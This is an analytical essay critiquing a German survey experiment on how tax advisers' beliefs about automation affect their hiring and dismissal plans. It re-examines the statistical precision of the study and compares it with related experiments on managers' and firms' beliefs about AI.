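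In the standard model of automation, lower costs lead to lower prices, which attract extra clients. Fixed fees mostly prevent this. A single firm can still win clients from its competitors, but the industry as a whole can grow only if it currently turns people away or leaves them waiting, which may well be the case given the shortage of staff.

Advisers have some room to vary their fees. The upper end of the range for a wage-tax application is four times the lower end. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Fünfte Verordnung zur Änderung der Steuerberatervergütungsverordnung* (2025), the latest amendment to the fee schedule, allows advisers to agree lower fees for work outside court if the fee is in proportion to the service, the responsibility and the risk of liability. It also sets a rate of €16.50 to €41 per quarter of an hour for work billed by time, so finishing that work faster lowers the bill.

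The fee schedule also changed around the time of the survey. According to a notice from the federal chamber, Bundessteuerberaterkammer's *Erhöhung der gesetzlichen Vergütung und andere Änderungen der StBVV* (2025), the upper house of parliament approved the amendment in March 2025. The amendment raised value-based fees by 6% on average and hourly fees by about 9% from July. Respondents who knew this may have expected to pay higher wages, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the four groups.

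### How the two-stage estimator works

Brüll and colleagues used two-stage least squares to estimate how a change in beliefs affects plans. The simplest way to analyse such an experiment is to subtract the control group's average plan from the average plan of those who saw official figures.

In the first stage, they predict each respondent's new estimate from the old one and from the group. For a single occupation, the equation is

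new estimate = α + β × old estimate + δ × informed + γ × (informed × old estimate),

where "informed" is 1 for respondents who saw official figures and 0 for the control group. The last term allows the information to have a different effect on people who started high. For tax clerks, with the combined group as the informed one, the published coefficients are α = 7.5, β = 0.886, δ = 17.1 and γ = −0.12. The equation then predicts the following new estimates for two advisers, one of whom began at 40% and the other at 80%.

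| Old estimate | Predicted new estimate, control group | Predicted new estimate, combined group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 55% | 12 points |
| 80% | 78% | 86% | 7 points |

The full version includes all three informed groups and the old estimates for all four occupations.

In the second stage, the researchers relate plans to the predicted estimates:

plan = constant + b₁ × clerk + b₂ × assistant + b₃ × adviser + b₄ × auditor.

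Each name stands for the predicted estimate for that occupation. To obtain a single effect, they multiply each coefficient by the average update in the combined group and add the results:

effect = 13.1 b₁ + 12.2 b₂ + 9.1 b₃ + 9.3 b₄.

The first stage isolates the differences in beliefs that the experiment created. Advisers who think that AI can do a lot may differ from sceptics in many other ways, so a direct comparison of their hiring plans would be a poor measure of the effect of their beliefs. Group assignment avoids this problem because it is random. Economists call it an *instrument*, a source of variation that isolates the effect of one thing on another. It is valid only if it affects hiring plans solely through advisers' beliefs.

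### How precise the estimates should be

Before the survey began, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2024) calculated the smallest effect that they would find in 80% of repetitions. The study's registration, *Automation and White Collar Employers*, gives this as 0.2 standard deviations with 400 respondents per group and 0.14 with 800.

The reported effect on revenue is much smaller, at 1.6 points. This is only about 0.07 standard deviations, because answers in the control group had a standard deviation of 23.93 points. The revenue regression also includes only 851 people, or about 213 per group. Yet the reported p-value is below 0.001, which means that if the true effect were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero in fewer than one in a thousand repetitions of the experiment.

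The figures in the paper make it possible to check how precise a plain comparison of groups would be, although Brüll and colleagues do not report such a calculation. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary between repetitions of the study, is

standard error = standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For revenue, this gives 1.9 points if all three informed groups are set against the control group, and 2.3 points if only the combined group is. An effect of 1.6 points would then be indistinguishable from zero. For a p-value below 0.001, the standard error has to be less than 0.5.

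The next table repeats the calculation for the other outcomes, assuming equal numbers of respondents in the four groups. All standard errors are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Respondents | Standard error, reported or implied by the p-value | Standard error, plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 851 | Below 0.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Profit | 843 | Below 0.8 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Wages | 1,285 | About 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
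| Advertised a job | 1,408 | 0.18 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Planned hiring | 1,089 | Not given in figures | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Dismissals | 1,043 | Not given in figures | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The published estimates for revenue, wages and job advertisements are about four to five times as precise as a plain comparison of the groups would be. A plain comparison would have needed at least 13,000 answers to reach the same precision for revenue.

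Accounting for other differences between respondents can make an estimate more precise. But to cut the standard error for revenue to a quarter, these differences would have to explain more than 90% of the variation in answers, and the published second-stage regression explains 2.3%.

### Where the extra precision comes from

The likely source is the advisers' old estimates. In the example above, information raised the predicted estimate by 12 points for one adviser and 7 for the other. But in the control group, the predictions for the two advisers differ by 35 points because one started with a higher estimate of automation.

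A two-stage analysis can remove such differences by including the old estimates in both stages. Vilfort and Zhang (2023) set up the method this way in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, so that only group assignment, alone or combined with the old estimates, acts as an instrument. In Brüll and colleagues' published tables, the second stage contains only four predicted estimates and a constant. Because the old estimates are left out of that stage, they also act as instruments, although they were not randomised.

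The equation in the main text allows for control variables, which could include the old estimates. But the researchers write that their results stay virtually the same without any controls. That could hardly be true if the old estimates had been included, because removing them would have made the estimates far more precise.

The size of the standard errors points the same way. If the estimates come mainly from differences in old beliefs, the standard error should be roughly

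(standard deviation of outcome ÷ √respondents) × (average update ÷ standard deviation of predicted beliefs).

Brüll and colleagues mention that the standard deviation of new estimates is typically about twice the average update, which makes it about 26 points for tax clerks. The first stage explains 68% of the variation in these estimates, so predicted beliefs have a standard deviation of about 21.6. With 1,408 respondents, of whom 1.3% advertised a job, the formula gives (11.3 ÷ 37.5) × (13.1 ÷ 21.6) ≈ 0.18 points, the same as the published figure. For revenue it gives about 0.5. This calculation simplifies by treating four beliefs as one, but it comes much closer than the plain comparison. A similar calculation shows that differences between groups account for only about a twentieth of the variation in predicted beliefs about tax clerks.

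In an appendix, the researchers defend their method by arguing that an adviser's old estimate already reflects characteristics such as ability and experience. Among advisers with the same old estimate, they argue, any change in beliefs due to the information is therefore as good as random. This is correct, but only when the analysis compares advisers with the same old estimate, which the second stage does not do.

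A second appendix presents what the researchers call reduced-form estimates, which agree closely with the main results. The term normally refers to a direct comparison of outcomes between groups, but the appendix plots how outcomes vary with the advisers' old estimates. If the main results also come mostly from those old estimates, the two should agree whether or not the information had any effect. A better test would be to check whether the effect calculated from group assignment equals the one calculated from the old estimates, as the researchers' own equations require. The researchers do not report the result.

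Vilfort and Zhang raise two further problems that including the old estimates would not solve. First, when the effect of information varies with the old estimate, as in the equation above, some respondents can enter the average with a negative weight. Vilfort and Zhang reanalysed an experiment on firms' expectations of economic growth with methods that avoid this, and the estimated effect on employment fell to 50% or 60% of its original size. Second, they warn that two-stage estimates are generally hard to interpret when information changes several beliefs at once, and it changed four of the tax advisers' beliefs.

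### What this means for hiring and dismissals

Suppose the information reduces planned hiring by one percentage point, but advisers who already believed in automation tend to run growing firms, which plan to hire one point more for unrelated reasons. An estimator that mixes the two comparisons could then find no effect. If those advisers instead tend to run shrinking firms, it could find a fall in hiring that the information did not cause.

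The published results are therefore best read mainly as correlations between advisers' beliefs and their plans. Advisers who consider their staff's work more automatable also expect AI to bring in more revenue and profit, but their hiring and dismissal plans differ little from those of more sceptical advisers. This suggests that belief in automation is not associated with large planned cuts, although it is not an experimental result.

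The experimental evidence on staffing is much less precise. A plain comparison that found no difference would still have a 95% confidence interval extending 2.2 to 2.7 points either side of zero for planned hiring and 3.5 to 4.2 points for dismissals, or roughly 15% to 20% of the control-group averages. Among firms with nine employees, if one in five had cancelled a single hire after seeing the official figures, average planned hiring would have fallen by 2.2 points, and the comparison would have failed to detect this drop about half of the time.

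Job advertisements provide little evidence because so few firms posted any. Only 1.3% of the 1,408 respondents, fewer than 20, advertised a job during the period, including about five in the control group. Given the standard error of a simple comparison between groups, the data would be compatible with anything from almost no advertisements to twice as many.

The average effect could be understated for another reason. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) points out that people whose decisions depend on a fact have often looked it up beforehand, so they learn little from the experiment and two-stage estimates give them little weight. For example, a tax adviser who was already deciding whether to replace a retiring clerk may have known a good deal about automation before the survey.

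The researchers could settle much of this by publishing the average hiring and dismissal plans in each of the four groups, or by adding the old estimates to the second stage. Until then, a large immediate change in staffing plans looks unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The lower hiring and dismissal plans of regular AI users call for the same caution, because they come from the same estimator applied to a smaller group.

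## The result for employers who already use AI regularly

Brüll and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for respondents who regularly use generative AI and for those who do not. The researchers estimate that the automation figures reduced both planned hiring and planned dismissals among regular users. Both estimated effects were close to zero among everyone else.

The experiment changed what advisers believed, not which tools they had, so the estimate does not measure the effect of using AI. It also does not compare users' hiring plans with those of non-users. For example, if regular users plan new hires equal to 16% of their staff without seeing the official figures and 14% after seeing them, while other advisers plan 12% either way, the information has lowered users' hiring plans by two percentage points, but users still plan to hire more than the others.

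Even the effect of the information is uncertain, because the estimate is based mostly on what advisers believed before the experiment. The published result probably means that regular AI users who thought more of the work could be automated planned fewer hires and dismissals than those who were more sceptical.

### The size of the fall

Brüll and colleagues present the result only in a chart without printed values, but its scale allows a rough estimate. The axis for staffing plans is marked at −5, −2.5 and 0 percentage points. Every estimate and confidence interval should therefore lie between −7.5 and +2.5, where the next marks would be, and at least one interval should reach about −5. That interval is probably the one for dismissals among regular users, because answers about dismissals varied more than answers about hiring and regular users are probably the smaller group. If that interval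 excludes zero, its central estimate is around −2.5 or lower.

A fall of three percentage points would be about an eighth of the control-group average of 23%. Among firms with nine employees, it would mean roughly one fewer dismissal over three years for every four firms. It is harder to tell from the scale how far planned hiring fell.

The researchers write that regular users expect "weaker employment growth", but this does not follow from a fall in both planned hiring and planned dismissals. If planned dismissals fall further than planned hiring, the firm ends up larger than it would have been. The researchers do not report the net effect, which they could calculate by subtracting each respondent's planned dismissals from planned hires.

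In the whole sample, too, respondents whose predicted belief about tax clerks was one standard deviation higher planned to hire 1.6 points less and dismiss 2.4 points less, holding their beliefs about the other three occupations constant. The hiring coefficient is significant at the 5% level, the dismissal coefficient only at the 10% level. The coefficients for the other occupations are all positive, which is why the overall effects are near zero. Brüll and colleagues advise against interpreting the four coefficients separately, because the beliefs move together. Still, fewer hires and fewer dismissals may go together among advisers in general, whether or not they have experience with AI.

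### Whether regular users differ from other employers

The result sounds more certain in some parts of the paper than in others.

| Part of the paper | What Brüll and colleagues write |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Hiring plans do not change; no mention of regular users |
| Introduction | Firms that regularly use AI reduce both dismissal and hiring plans |
| Summary of all subgroups | Effects are largely uniform, and most differences are neither substantial nor statistically significant; experience with AI nevertheless "seems to reduce employee turnover" |
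| Conclusion | Regular users lower both plans "somewhat" |

These statements can all be true because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another, even when the difference between the two effects is not significant. The numbers below are invented but are of a size that would fit the chart.

| | Estimated effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | −2.5 | 1.2 | −4.9 to −0.1 |
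| Other respondents | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.5 to +0.9 |
| Difference | −2.2 | 1.3 | −4.8 to +0.4 |

The true effect could be the same in both groups. The effect among users is barely significant and the effect among the others is close to zero, but the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.3, so its confidence interval includes zero.

The researchers would need to test the difference between the two groups to claim that experience with AI changes how employers respond. They report no such test for staffing plans. For the financial questions, they note that the two groups' intervals overlap substantially, but this is only a rough guide because intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

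The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers made 36 comparisons. They split the sample in six ways, by AI use, firm size, age, legal form, how soon people replied to the invitation and how long they took to finish, and compared six outcomes for each split. If none of these characteristics made any difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. The real chance is lower because the outcomes are related, but one striking result would still not be surprising.

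Hiring and dismissals could both fall by chance because both are measured as shares of the same staff total. One hire or dismissal equals a third of the staff in a firm of three but only 5% in a firm of 20. A few small firms that plan a lot of both could therefore shift the two averages together.

### Who counts as a regular user

Brüll and colleagues do not define "regular", but they could have based it on either of two questions in their questionnaire. Before the experiment, they asked how often respondents worked with text-generating tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". Afterwards, they asked how often respondents used AI products made specifically for tax advisers, with "Use them regularly" as one possible answer. The chart's title refers to "baseline" AI use, which fits the first question, but the chart's labels are closer to the wording of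 the second.

The choice of question matters because seeing the official figures may have changed how people described their own use of AI. If so, the regular users who saw the figures would no longer be comparable with those in the control group, even though people were assigned to the groups at random. The earlier question avoids this problem.

The group of regular users is small if the researchers relied on the earlier question and counted "often" and "always" as regular use. Those answers came from 16% of respondents in firms with up to three employees, 15% in firms with four to seven, 22% in firms with eight to ten and 24% in larger firms, or about a fifth of the sample overall. With only 1,043 usable answers about dismissals and 1,089 about hiring, that would mean about 210 to 220 regular users, or just over 50 in each of the four experimental groups.

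With about 53 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is roughly 0.55 standard deviations (9 points for hiring and 14 points for dismissals), up from the registered 0.2. A true fall of three points would usually go undetected.

These numbers also suggest that the result does not come mainly from random assignment. With so few users, a simple comparison of the groups would give a confidence interval for dismissals at least 14 points wide. The whole chart covers less than 10 points, so the published interval must be narrower, presumably because of the advisers' old estimates, as in the main results. If "regular" also included people who answered "sometimes", the group could contain up to half of the sample, but the interval for dismissals from a simple comparison would still fill nearly the entire chart.

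The earlier question was about the respondent's own work, so it is a poor measure of how much the firm uses AI. A partner may never open ChatGPT while the firm's clerks use it all day. A quarter of the respondents were employees rather than self-employed, and some of them may have little say in hiring.

### Whether the researchers planned the split

Brüll and colleagues' public registration lists employment plans and separation plans among the primary outcomes and the frequency of AI use among the secondary outcomes. It mentions no split by AI use, though they may have planned the split in the part of the registration that isn't public. Even so, a subgroup should be based on something the information can't change, and listing AI use as an outcome implies that the information might change it.

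The researchers justify the split by citing Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that better-paid and more experienced workers adopt generative AI earlier. That is a reason to look at users separately, but it does not predict that users would lower both hiring and dismissals. The researchers explain this result only after presenting it, so it is best treated as exploratory unless a non-public plan shows otherwise.

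### What advisers may have counted as dismissals

In the control group, planned dismissals averaged 23% of staff over three years and planned hiring less than 14%. For a firm with nine employees, that is about two dismissals and one hire. Carrying out these plans would shrink the firms by almost a tenth, even if nobody resigned or retired. But tax clerks are scarce, and Brüll and colleagues note that dismissals are rare in such a market.

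This is partly because only the dismissal question was hypothetical, and many respondents may not have expected its scenario to happen by 2027.

The answer form may also have raised the figure. It had one row for staff the firm would reassign and another for staff it would dismiss, with a box for each year from 2025 to 2027. The hiring question told respondents to enter the new hires "in each year", but the dismissal question asked only for the number of affected staff. An adviser who expected automation to make one clerk redundant could have entered that clerk in all three boxes, which would count as three dismissals. The researchers excluded a few respondents who planned to dismiss more than 100% of their staff, the kind of answer this misunderstanding would produce.

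Some respondents may have counted people who would leave anyway as dismissals. Brüll and colleagues state that the figure excludes resignations and retirements, but the published English translation of the question does not include that instruction. The form also had no row for a retiring clerk whom the firm would not replace, so an adviser planning to shrink through attrition might have used the dismissal row. If resignations and retirements totaled just under 8% of staff a year, they would reach 23% over three years. Ordinary departures could easily produce a figure of this size, though this does not prove that respondents counted them.

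The hypothetical wording of the dismissal question could lower the number of dismissals firms report without changing what they intend to do. An adviser who is sceptical about automation has to imagine a very different office when reading "if tasks could be replaced by automation", and may report many dismissals. An adviser who believes that machines can already do most of the work has less to imagine, and may report what the firm would really do, which is to dismiss hardly anyone. Stronger belief in automation would then go with fewer reported dismissals. The wording would not explain the lower hiring plans, because the hiring question had no such condition.

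### Why both plans might fall

Brüll and colleagues conclude that firms with AI experience expect efficiency gains to let them grow without hiring proportionally more staff. This explanation is reasonable for an industry with a shortage of clerks.

The information raised revenue and profit expectations by an estimated amount that was larger among respondents who did not use AI regularly. This does not fit well with the idea that regular users planned to grow with the staff they have, because the information would then probably have raised their expectations at least as much as other people's. The researchers call the larger increases a possible catch-up effect, in which firms new to AI see more room for improvement. But those firms did not lower their hiring plans, even though they expected at least as much benefit. Perhaps only experienced users know how to turn efficiency gains into less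 hiring, but the researchers have no direct evidence for this.

They also suggest that experience with AI reduces employee turnover. Turnover normally includes resignations, but the survey had no question about them. If respondents did enter all leavers as dismissals, this is more plausible, because a firm that expects fewer people to leave needs fewer replacements. If respondents took the question as hypothetical, the link is weak, because a firm does not cancel a real hire because it would dismiss fewer people in an imagined situation.

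Greater uncertainty about staffing needs could also lower both hiring and dismissal plans. Someone who has seen a chatbot get tax law wrong might become less certain after reading that machines can do 100% of a clerk's core tasks, or might disregard the figure. Respondents gave a single best estimate of automatability but were not asked how confident they were, so the data cannot distinguish between these reactions.

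Another possibility is that the result reflects the kinds of firms that use and believe in AI. In Bundessteuerberaterkammer's *STAX 2024* (2025), a survey of 5,815 German tax advisers, joint practices used an average of 10.7 out of 16 digital tools, while sole practices used 6.9. Only a minority of each used AI chatbots. Firms that used more digital tools had seen better growth in revenue and profit over the previous three years, even after the analysts accounted for practice type, the adviser's age, client mix and staff numbers.

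Such differences could contribute to the effect among regular users because the estimator does not rely on random assignment alone but also compares believers with sceptics. In the chamber's survey, 33% of partners in joint practices thought that AI could take over all or nearly all filing of tax returns and similar declarations, compared with 23% of sole practitioners. Partners were also more likely to say that one of the greatest benefits of digitalisation was coping with the shortage of skilled workers by needing fewer staff (58% against 31%). An adviser who believes in automation may therefore run a firm that has already bought software because it couldn't fill its posts. Such a firm might plan few hires because it has found another way to do the work, and few dismissals because it is still short of people. Size alone is a less likely explanation, since Brüll and colleagues found broadly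 similar effects in firms above and below the median size.

Chance and differences between believers and sceptics seem at least as likely as any explanation that involves experience with AI. Either could produce the result without AI users responding differently from other employers, and the published results do not establish that users did.

### What a replication would need

Brüll and colleagues could narrow the possibilities with their existing data. They could define regular use, publish users' average hiring and dismissal plans in each of the four groups, and test whether the effects differ from those among other respondents. They could also report how many staff each group would reassign. If informed users planned fewer dismissals and more reassignments, that would support the idea that AI helps firms find other work for their staff.

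A new experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose researchers divide both regular users and other employers evenly between an informed group and a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two effects, they would need

users = other employers = 8 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)².

The required sample is about 4,300 employers who use AI regularly and 4,300 who do not, for a difference of three points in planned dismissals and a standard deviation of 24.7 points. The German experiment obtained 1,043 usable answers on dismissals from more than 80,000 email addresses. The chamber's survey had a higher response rate, 25%, but even its full sample would be too small.

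Researchers could survey fewer people by asking about staffing plans both before and after showing the information. If the two answers had a 0.9 correlation, accounting for the earlier one would remove about 80% of the unexplained variation, and roughly 800 people of each kind would be enough. But respondents may repeat their first answer to appear consistent.

The questions would also need to change so that employers report expected hires, dismissals, resignations and retirements separately, without a hypothetical condition, and state how sure they are of each. Researchers should measure the respondent's and the firm's AI use beforehand and register the comparison between users and others in advance. They could then check the plans against employment records two or three years later. To find out how using AI affects staffing, they would also have to assign the tools at random, for example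 by giving some firms paid licences a year before the rest.

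## Other experiments that changed managers' beliefs about AI

Other researchers have given people new information about AI and then recorded their plans. Most of these experiments are about whether people adopt AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) also measured staffing plans, so it is the closest comparison with the German experiment.

### A video about job losses

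In November 2025, Merritt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online survey panel. Every respondent supervised at least one employee, and they ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders. After questions about their team, their firm and their plans, each of them watched one of three two-minute videos, which a computer picked at random:

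- The control video (40% of respondents) listed facts about major AI companies and their products.
- The productivity video (30%) summarised studies in which AI tools made people more productive.
- The displacement video (30%) covered research on which jobs are exposed to AI and early evidence of its effects on employment. Its sources included a newspaper article about chief executives who expect AI to wipe out jobs.

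The researchers piloted a control video about the history of AI but replaced it in case it changed beliefs about productivity. In the German experiment, by contrast, the control group also watched a video about automation.

The table shows how the other two videos changed managers' answers relative to the control video, in standard deviations. All standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.06.

| Outcome | Displacement video | Productivity video |
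|---|---|---|
| Intends to adopt or expand AI in the team | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Would argue for more AI use in the organisation | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| Expected change in the team's headcount over the next year | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Would argue for hiring and against layoffs | 0.00 | −0.07 |

After watching the displacement video, about two-thirds of managers scored below the control group's average for intended adoption, compared with half of the control group. The effect on expected headcount was half as large, with 58% scoring below the control group's average. The headcount effect is still nearly four standard errors from zero and comes from a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups, so it is much stronger evidence than the German estimates for staffing.

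After learning of AI's power to displace people, managers planned to use less AI and employ fewer people. This suggests they didn't see AI mainly as a substitute for staff, because they would then have planned to use more AI as they cut staff.

Expected headcount fell by 0.33 standard deviations in the United States and by 0.08 in Britain, where the fall was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjustment costs should make the fall larger in Britain, because dismissal law is stricter there and severance makes firms more reluctant to hire for jobs that may disappear. But the gap between the countries is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for other differences between respondents, so it may not be real.

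The productivity video changed little, probably because most managers already agreed with it. More than 70% had a positive view of AI before watching any video, and about 70% expected their team to use more of it over the coming year.

### Fewer hires or more dismissals

Managers answered the headcount question for the three most common occupations in their team, on a scale from 1 (major reduction) to 5 (major increase). A lower answer could mean fewer hires, more dismissals or more posts left empty after people leave. A manager who cut planned hires and planned dismissals by the same number would give the same answer as before. Brüll and colleagues report a fall in both for regular AI users, which this question would miss unless one fell by more than the other.

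Merritt and colleagues asked managers separately whether they would argue for hiring and whether they would argue for layoffs, but combined the answers into one index, in which support for hiring and opposition to layoffs both count as positive. If the displacement video had made managers less willing to argue for either, the two changes would have cancelled out and the index would have stayed at zero, as it did. The researchers note that the parts of each index moved in similar ways, so large offsetting changes are unlikely, though smaller ones are possible.

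The displacement video reduced expected headcount more among managers who had planned to expand their teams. This fits the idea that uncertainty makes employers hold back from hiring. Uncertainty should also make managers who had planned cuts postpone some of them, which would raise their expected headcount. The researchers divided managers at the median of their earlier plans, so the lower group includes both managers who planned cuts and managers who planned no change. A separate estimate for those who had planned cuts would show whether they postponed any.

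The researchers estimated the video's effects with and without accounting for managers' views of AI's benefits and risks. If an effect shrinks when these views are accounted for, they can explain the difference. They explained about 70% of the fall in intended adoption but less than 22% of the fall in expected headcount. The researchers suggest that a general sense of uncertainty may explain the rest, though they did not measure it. The method is also limited because managers were randomly assigned to videos, but the changes in their views of AI were not random.

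### Whether existing AI use made a difference

Before the main survey for *AI Adoption, Manager Beliefs, and Hiring Intentions*, Dominski et al. (2025) registered a plan to compare managers by characteristics that included existing AI use. This makes a chance finding easier to recognise than in the German experiment, whose public registration does not include this comparison.

Merritt and colleagues divided managers by how often their teams used AI. Nearly 75% reported use at least a few times a week, so many in the lower half also had some experience. The productivity video raised willingness to argue for more AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams used AI less, but had no such effect among the others. The displacement video's effects were largely the same across different types of managers, and the researchers do not list team AI use among the exceptions.

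This result neither supports nor rules out the idea that experienced users change their staffing plans differently. If the split divides the managers in half, the difference between the two groups' effects has a standard error of about 0.11 standard deviations, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.22 standard deviations in each direction. That is as large as the average effect on headcount.

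Familiarity with AI alone does not easily explain two other differences between groups of managers. The displacement video hardly changed expected headcount among managers who had no positive view of AI beforehand, which might suggest that enthusiasts respond more. But the video lowered expected headcount more among managers who reported little support for AI from their executives.

### German firms one year later

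*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) used a large survey of German firms to give some of them information about AI, and measured actual adoption a year later, not only plans. The experiment's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), planned for about 6,000 firms in June 2024, divided into three groups of roughly equal size. One group received no information. The second learned of recent studies that had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI. The third learned how many firms in their industry had been using AI a year earlier.

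Those industry figures were already out of date. The share of firms using AI across the German economy had risen from 13.3% to 27% in a year, according to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Both kinds of information led firms to believe that AI could increase productivity by more than they had thought, whether their initial expectations were low or high. Firms did not become more certain of their answers, so employers who were delaying hiring and dismissals because of uncertainty would have had no reason to stop waiting.

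One year later, the information had made AI adoption more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. In a large company, the respondent may have no say over what the firm buys.

News of productivity gains led some German firms to adopt AI, while the similar video in the study by Merritt and colleagues had no detectable effect on adoption plans. Timing may explain the difference. In mid-2024, nearly three-quarters of German firms did not use AI, whereas by late 2025 most of the American and British managers had teams that used it every week.

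Menkhoff also found that when firms received news about their competitors, those that already used AI cut their prices, and those that did not became more optimistic about their business. Lower prices could lead to more hiring if they bring in enough extra work, or could just reduce profits if competitors cut their prices too.

The registration listed labour demand among the main outcomes. The paper's abstract reports effects on beliefs, adoption, prices and business expectations, but does not report any on employment. The experiment is therefore evidence that a change in beliefs can lead a firm to adopt AI, but it does not establish what happens to the firm's staff.

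### Why it matters to follow firms over time

Managers who have just watched a video about job losses may answer differently than they would a month later. Merritt and colleagues measured all their outcomes in the same sitting, so they cannot tell a passing reaction from a lasting change of plan. An immediate survey can also miss slower effects, since a firm may need six months to choose and install an AI system and another year to discover that it can leave a vacated post empty.

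In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms to tell half of them how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robotics. The information raised the share of firms planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the researchers cannot rule out a modest one. Many of the same firms answer the survey every year, so the researchers may be able to ask them again what they have adopted. They may also be able to trace effects on employment, since the experiment's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (AEA RCT Registry), raises the possibility of using administrative records to measure how many people each firm employs.

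Even then, an effect on employment would be hard to detect. If the information led an extra 5% of firms to adopt AI, and each ended the year with 4% fewer staff than it would otherwise have had, average employment among the informed firms would be only 0.2% lower. If annual staff growth has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a comparison of 2,000 informed firms with 2,000 others has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The researchers would need about 88,000 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A follow-up that found no change in employment would therefore provide little evidence about how AI affects staffing in the firms that adopt it.

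The difference between the groups shrinks as firms in the control group learn the same facts from other sources, such as the news, and adopt AI themselves.

Even if the information clearly affected employment, AI adoption might not be the cause. The information would not be a valid instrument for adoption if it also affected staffing in other ways. Menkhoff's results suggest it might, since firms that already used AI changed their prices after learning about their competitors.

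### Workers and startup founders

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and researchers from the Bank of Japan and the Bank of Korea ran an experiment with full-time workers in Japan and the United States. On average, these workers expected generative AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five years. The researchers then told some of them that experts expected it to replace 14% of current jobs, and told the others 47%.

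Workers moved their one-year forecasts only slightly towards the expert figure. In Japan, they closed about 3% of the gap between their own forecast and the experts'. But for each percentage point they raised their forecast, they became 4.9 points more likely to intend to use generative AI at work. On these estimates, a Japanese worker who expected 10% and then saw the 47% figure would raise the forecast by about one point and become roughly five points more likely to plan to use AI. American workers showed no such increase. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that Japan had more room to catch up, as 31% of Japanese respondents used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of Americans.

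The experiment provides little evidence about hiring, because most workers do not decide how many people their firm employs. College-educated Americans who came to expect more job replacement also expected lower demand for labour, but they were forecasting changes in the economy rather than describing plans for their own workplace.

Startup founders, by contrast, usually decide both whom to hire and what software to buy. Colaiacovo (2025), in *The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)*, designed an experiment that asks founders how often AI will be able to handle a customer service enquiry at their firm as well as a skilled person could. It also asks how likely they are, 18 months from now, to give such an enquiry to a person, a person working with AI, or AI alone. The founders then see accurate information, either optimistic or pessimistic, about what AI can currently do, and can revise their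 answers.

The two questions separate what a founder thinks AI can do from what they would let it do. A founder might believe that AI handles 90% of enquiries well and still want a person to answer every customer. The German survey recorded beliefs about what machines could do and plans to adopt AI, but an adviser can adopt AI and still have staff do most of the work.

Colaiacovo also planned to compare startups that already have customer service staff with those that have none, which is useful for examining the theory of adjustment costs. A startup without such staff can give the work to AI by not hiring, whereas one that already employs people would have to dismiss them, move them or wait for them to leave. Founders without such staff should therefore be more willing to delegate the work to AI, even if both groups have the same opinion of it. The registration does not list hiring as an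 outcome. The design also has no group that receives no information, so it can measure the difference between the effects of good and bad news but not the effect of either alone.

### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Who answered | Their say over hiring | What they learned | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brüll and colleagues | German tax advisers, mostly self-employed | Usually high | Share of tasks that technology could do | Plans for AI, hiring and dismissals; job advertisements |
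| Merritt and colleagues | American and British managers, mostly employees | Varies | Evidence of job losses or productivity gains | Plans for AI and headcount |
| Menkhoff | Representatives of German firms | Varies | Productivity studies or adoption in their industry | Beliefs, prices, AI adoption a year later |
| Cullen and colleagues | Representatives of Italian firms, often owners or executives | Usually high | Adoption among competitors | Plans for AI and robots |
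| Indeed Hiring Lab | Japanese and American workers | Probably little | Forecast that AI will replace 14% or 47% of jobs | Intention to use AI; economic expectations |
| Colaiacovo | Startup founders | High | Good or bad news about AI in customer service | Beliefs about AI and willingness to delegate to it |

Even managers who supervise large teams can have limited influence over staffing. In the study by Merritt and colleagues, 15% of the American managers and 10% of the British ones reported that their firm had an AI-related hiring freeze. The headcount they expected may partly reflect what they thought their superiors would allow.

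### Why intended adoption fell among managers and rose among tax advisers

Brüll and colleagues estimate that tax advisers became 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt AI after learning how automatable their staff's tasks are. The displacement video had the opposite effect on American and British managers, though both messages were about machines doing people's work.

The tax advisers saw a figure for what technology could do, which an employer can easily read as a possible saving. They also raised their expectations of revenue and profit. The displacement video was about the harm to workers, and managers who watched it saw more risks in AI and fewer benefits. Software that can replace staff must be fairly capable, so managers who saw fewer benefits seem to have taken the video as bad news about AI in general. Some may have been expressing disapproval more than describing a plan.

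The two groups also had different interests. Three-quarters of the tax advisers were self-employed, so most would keep at least part of any saving. Only about 6% of the managers were self-employed. For the other managers, more automation could mean a smaller team and perhaps the loss of their own job, while the savings would go to the firm. Self-interest may also explain why Japanese workers responded to news of job replacement by planning to use AI more. Workers who fear replacement can make themselves more valuable by learning to use AI tools, but managers who introduce the tools may lose their team sooner.

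Tax firms also have trouble finding clerks. An adviser with two unfilled posts can adopt AI without displacing anyone, and the survey's opening video had already suggested that AI might relieve the shortage.

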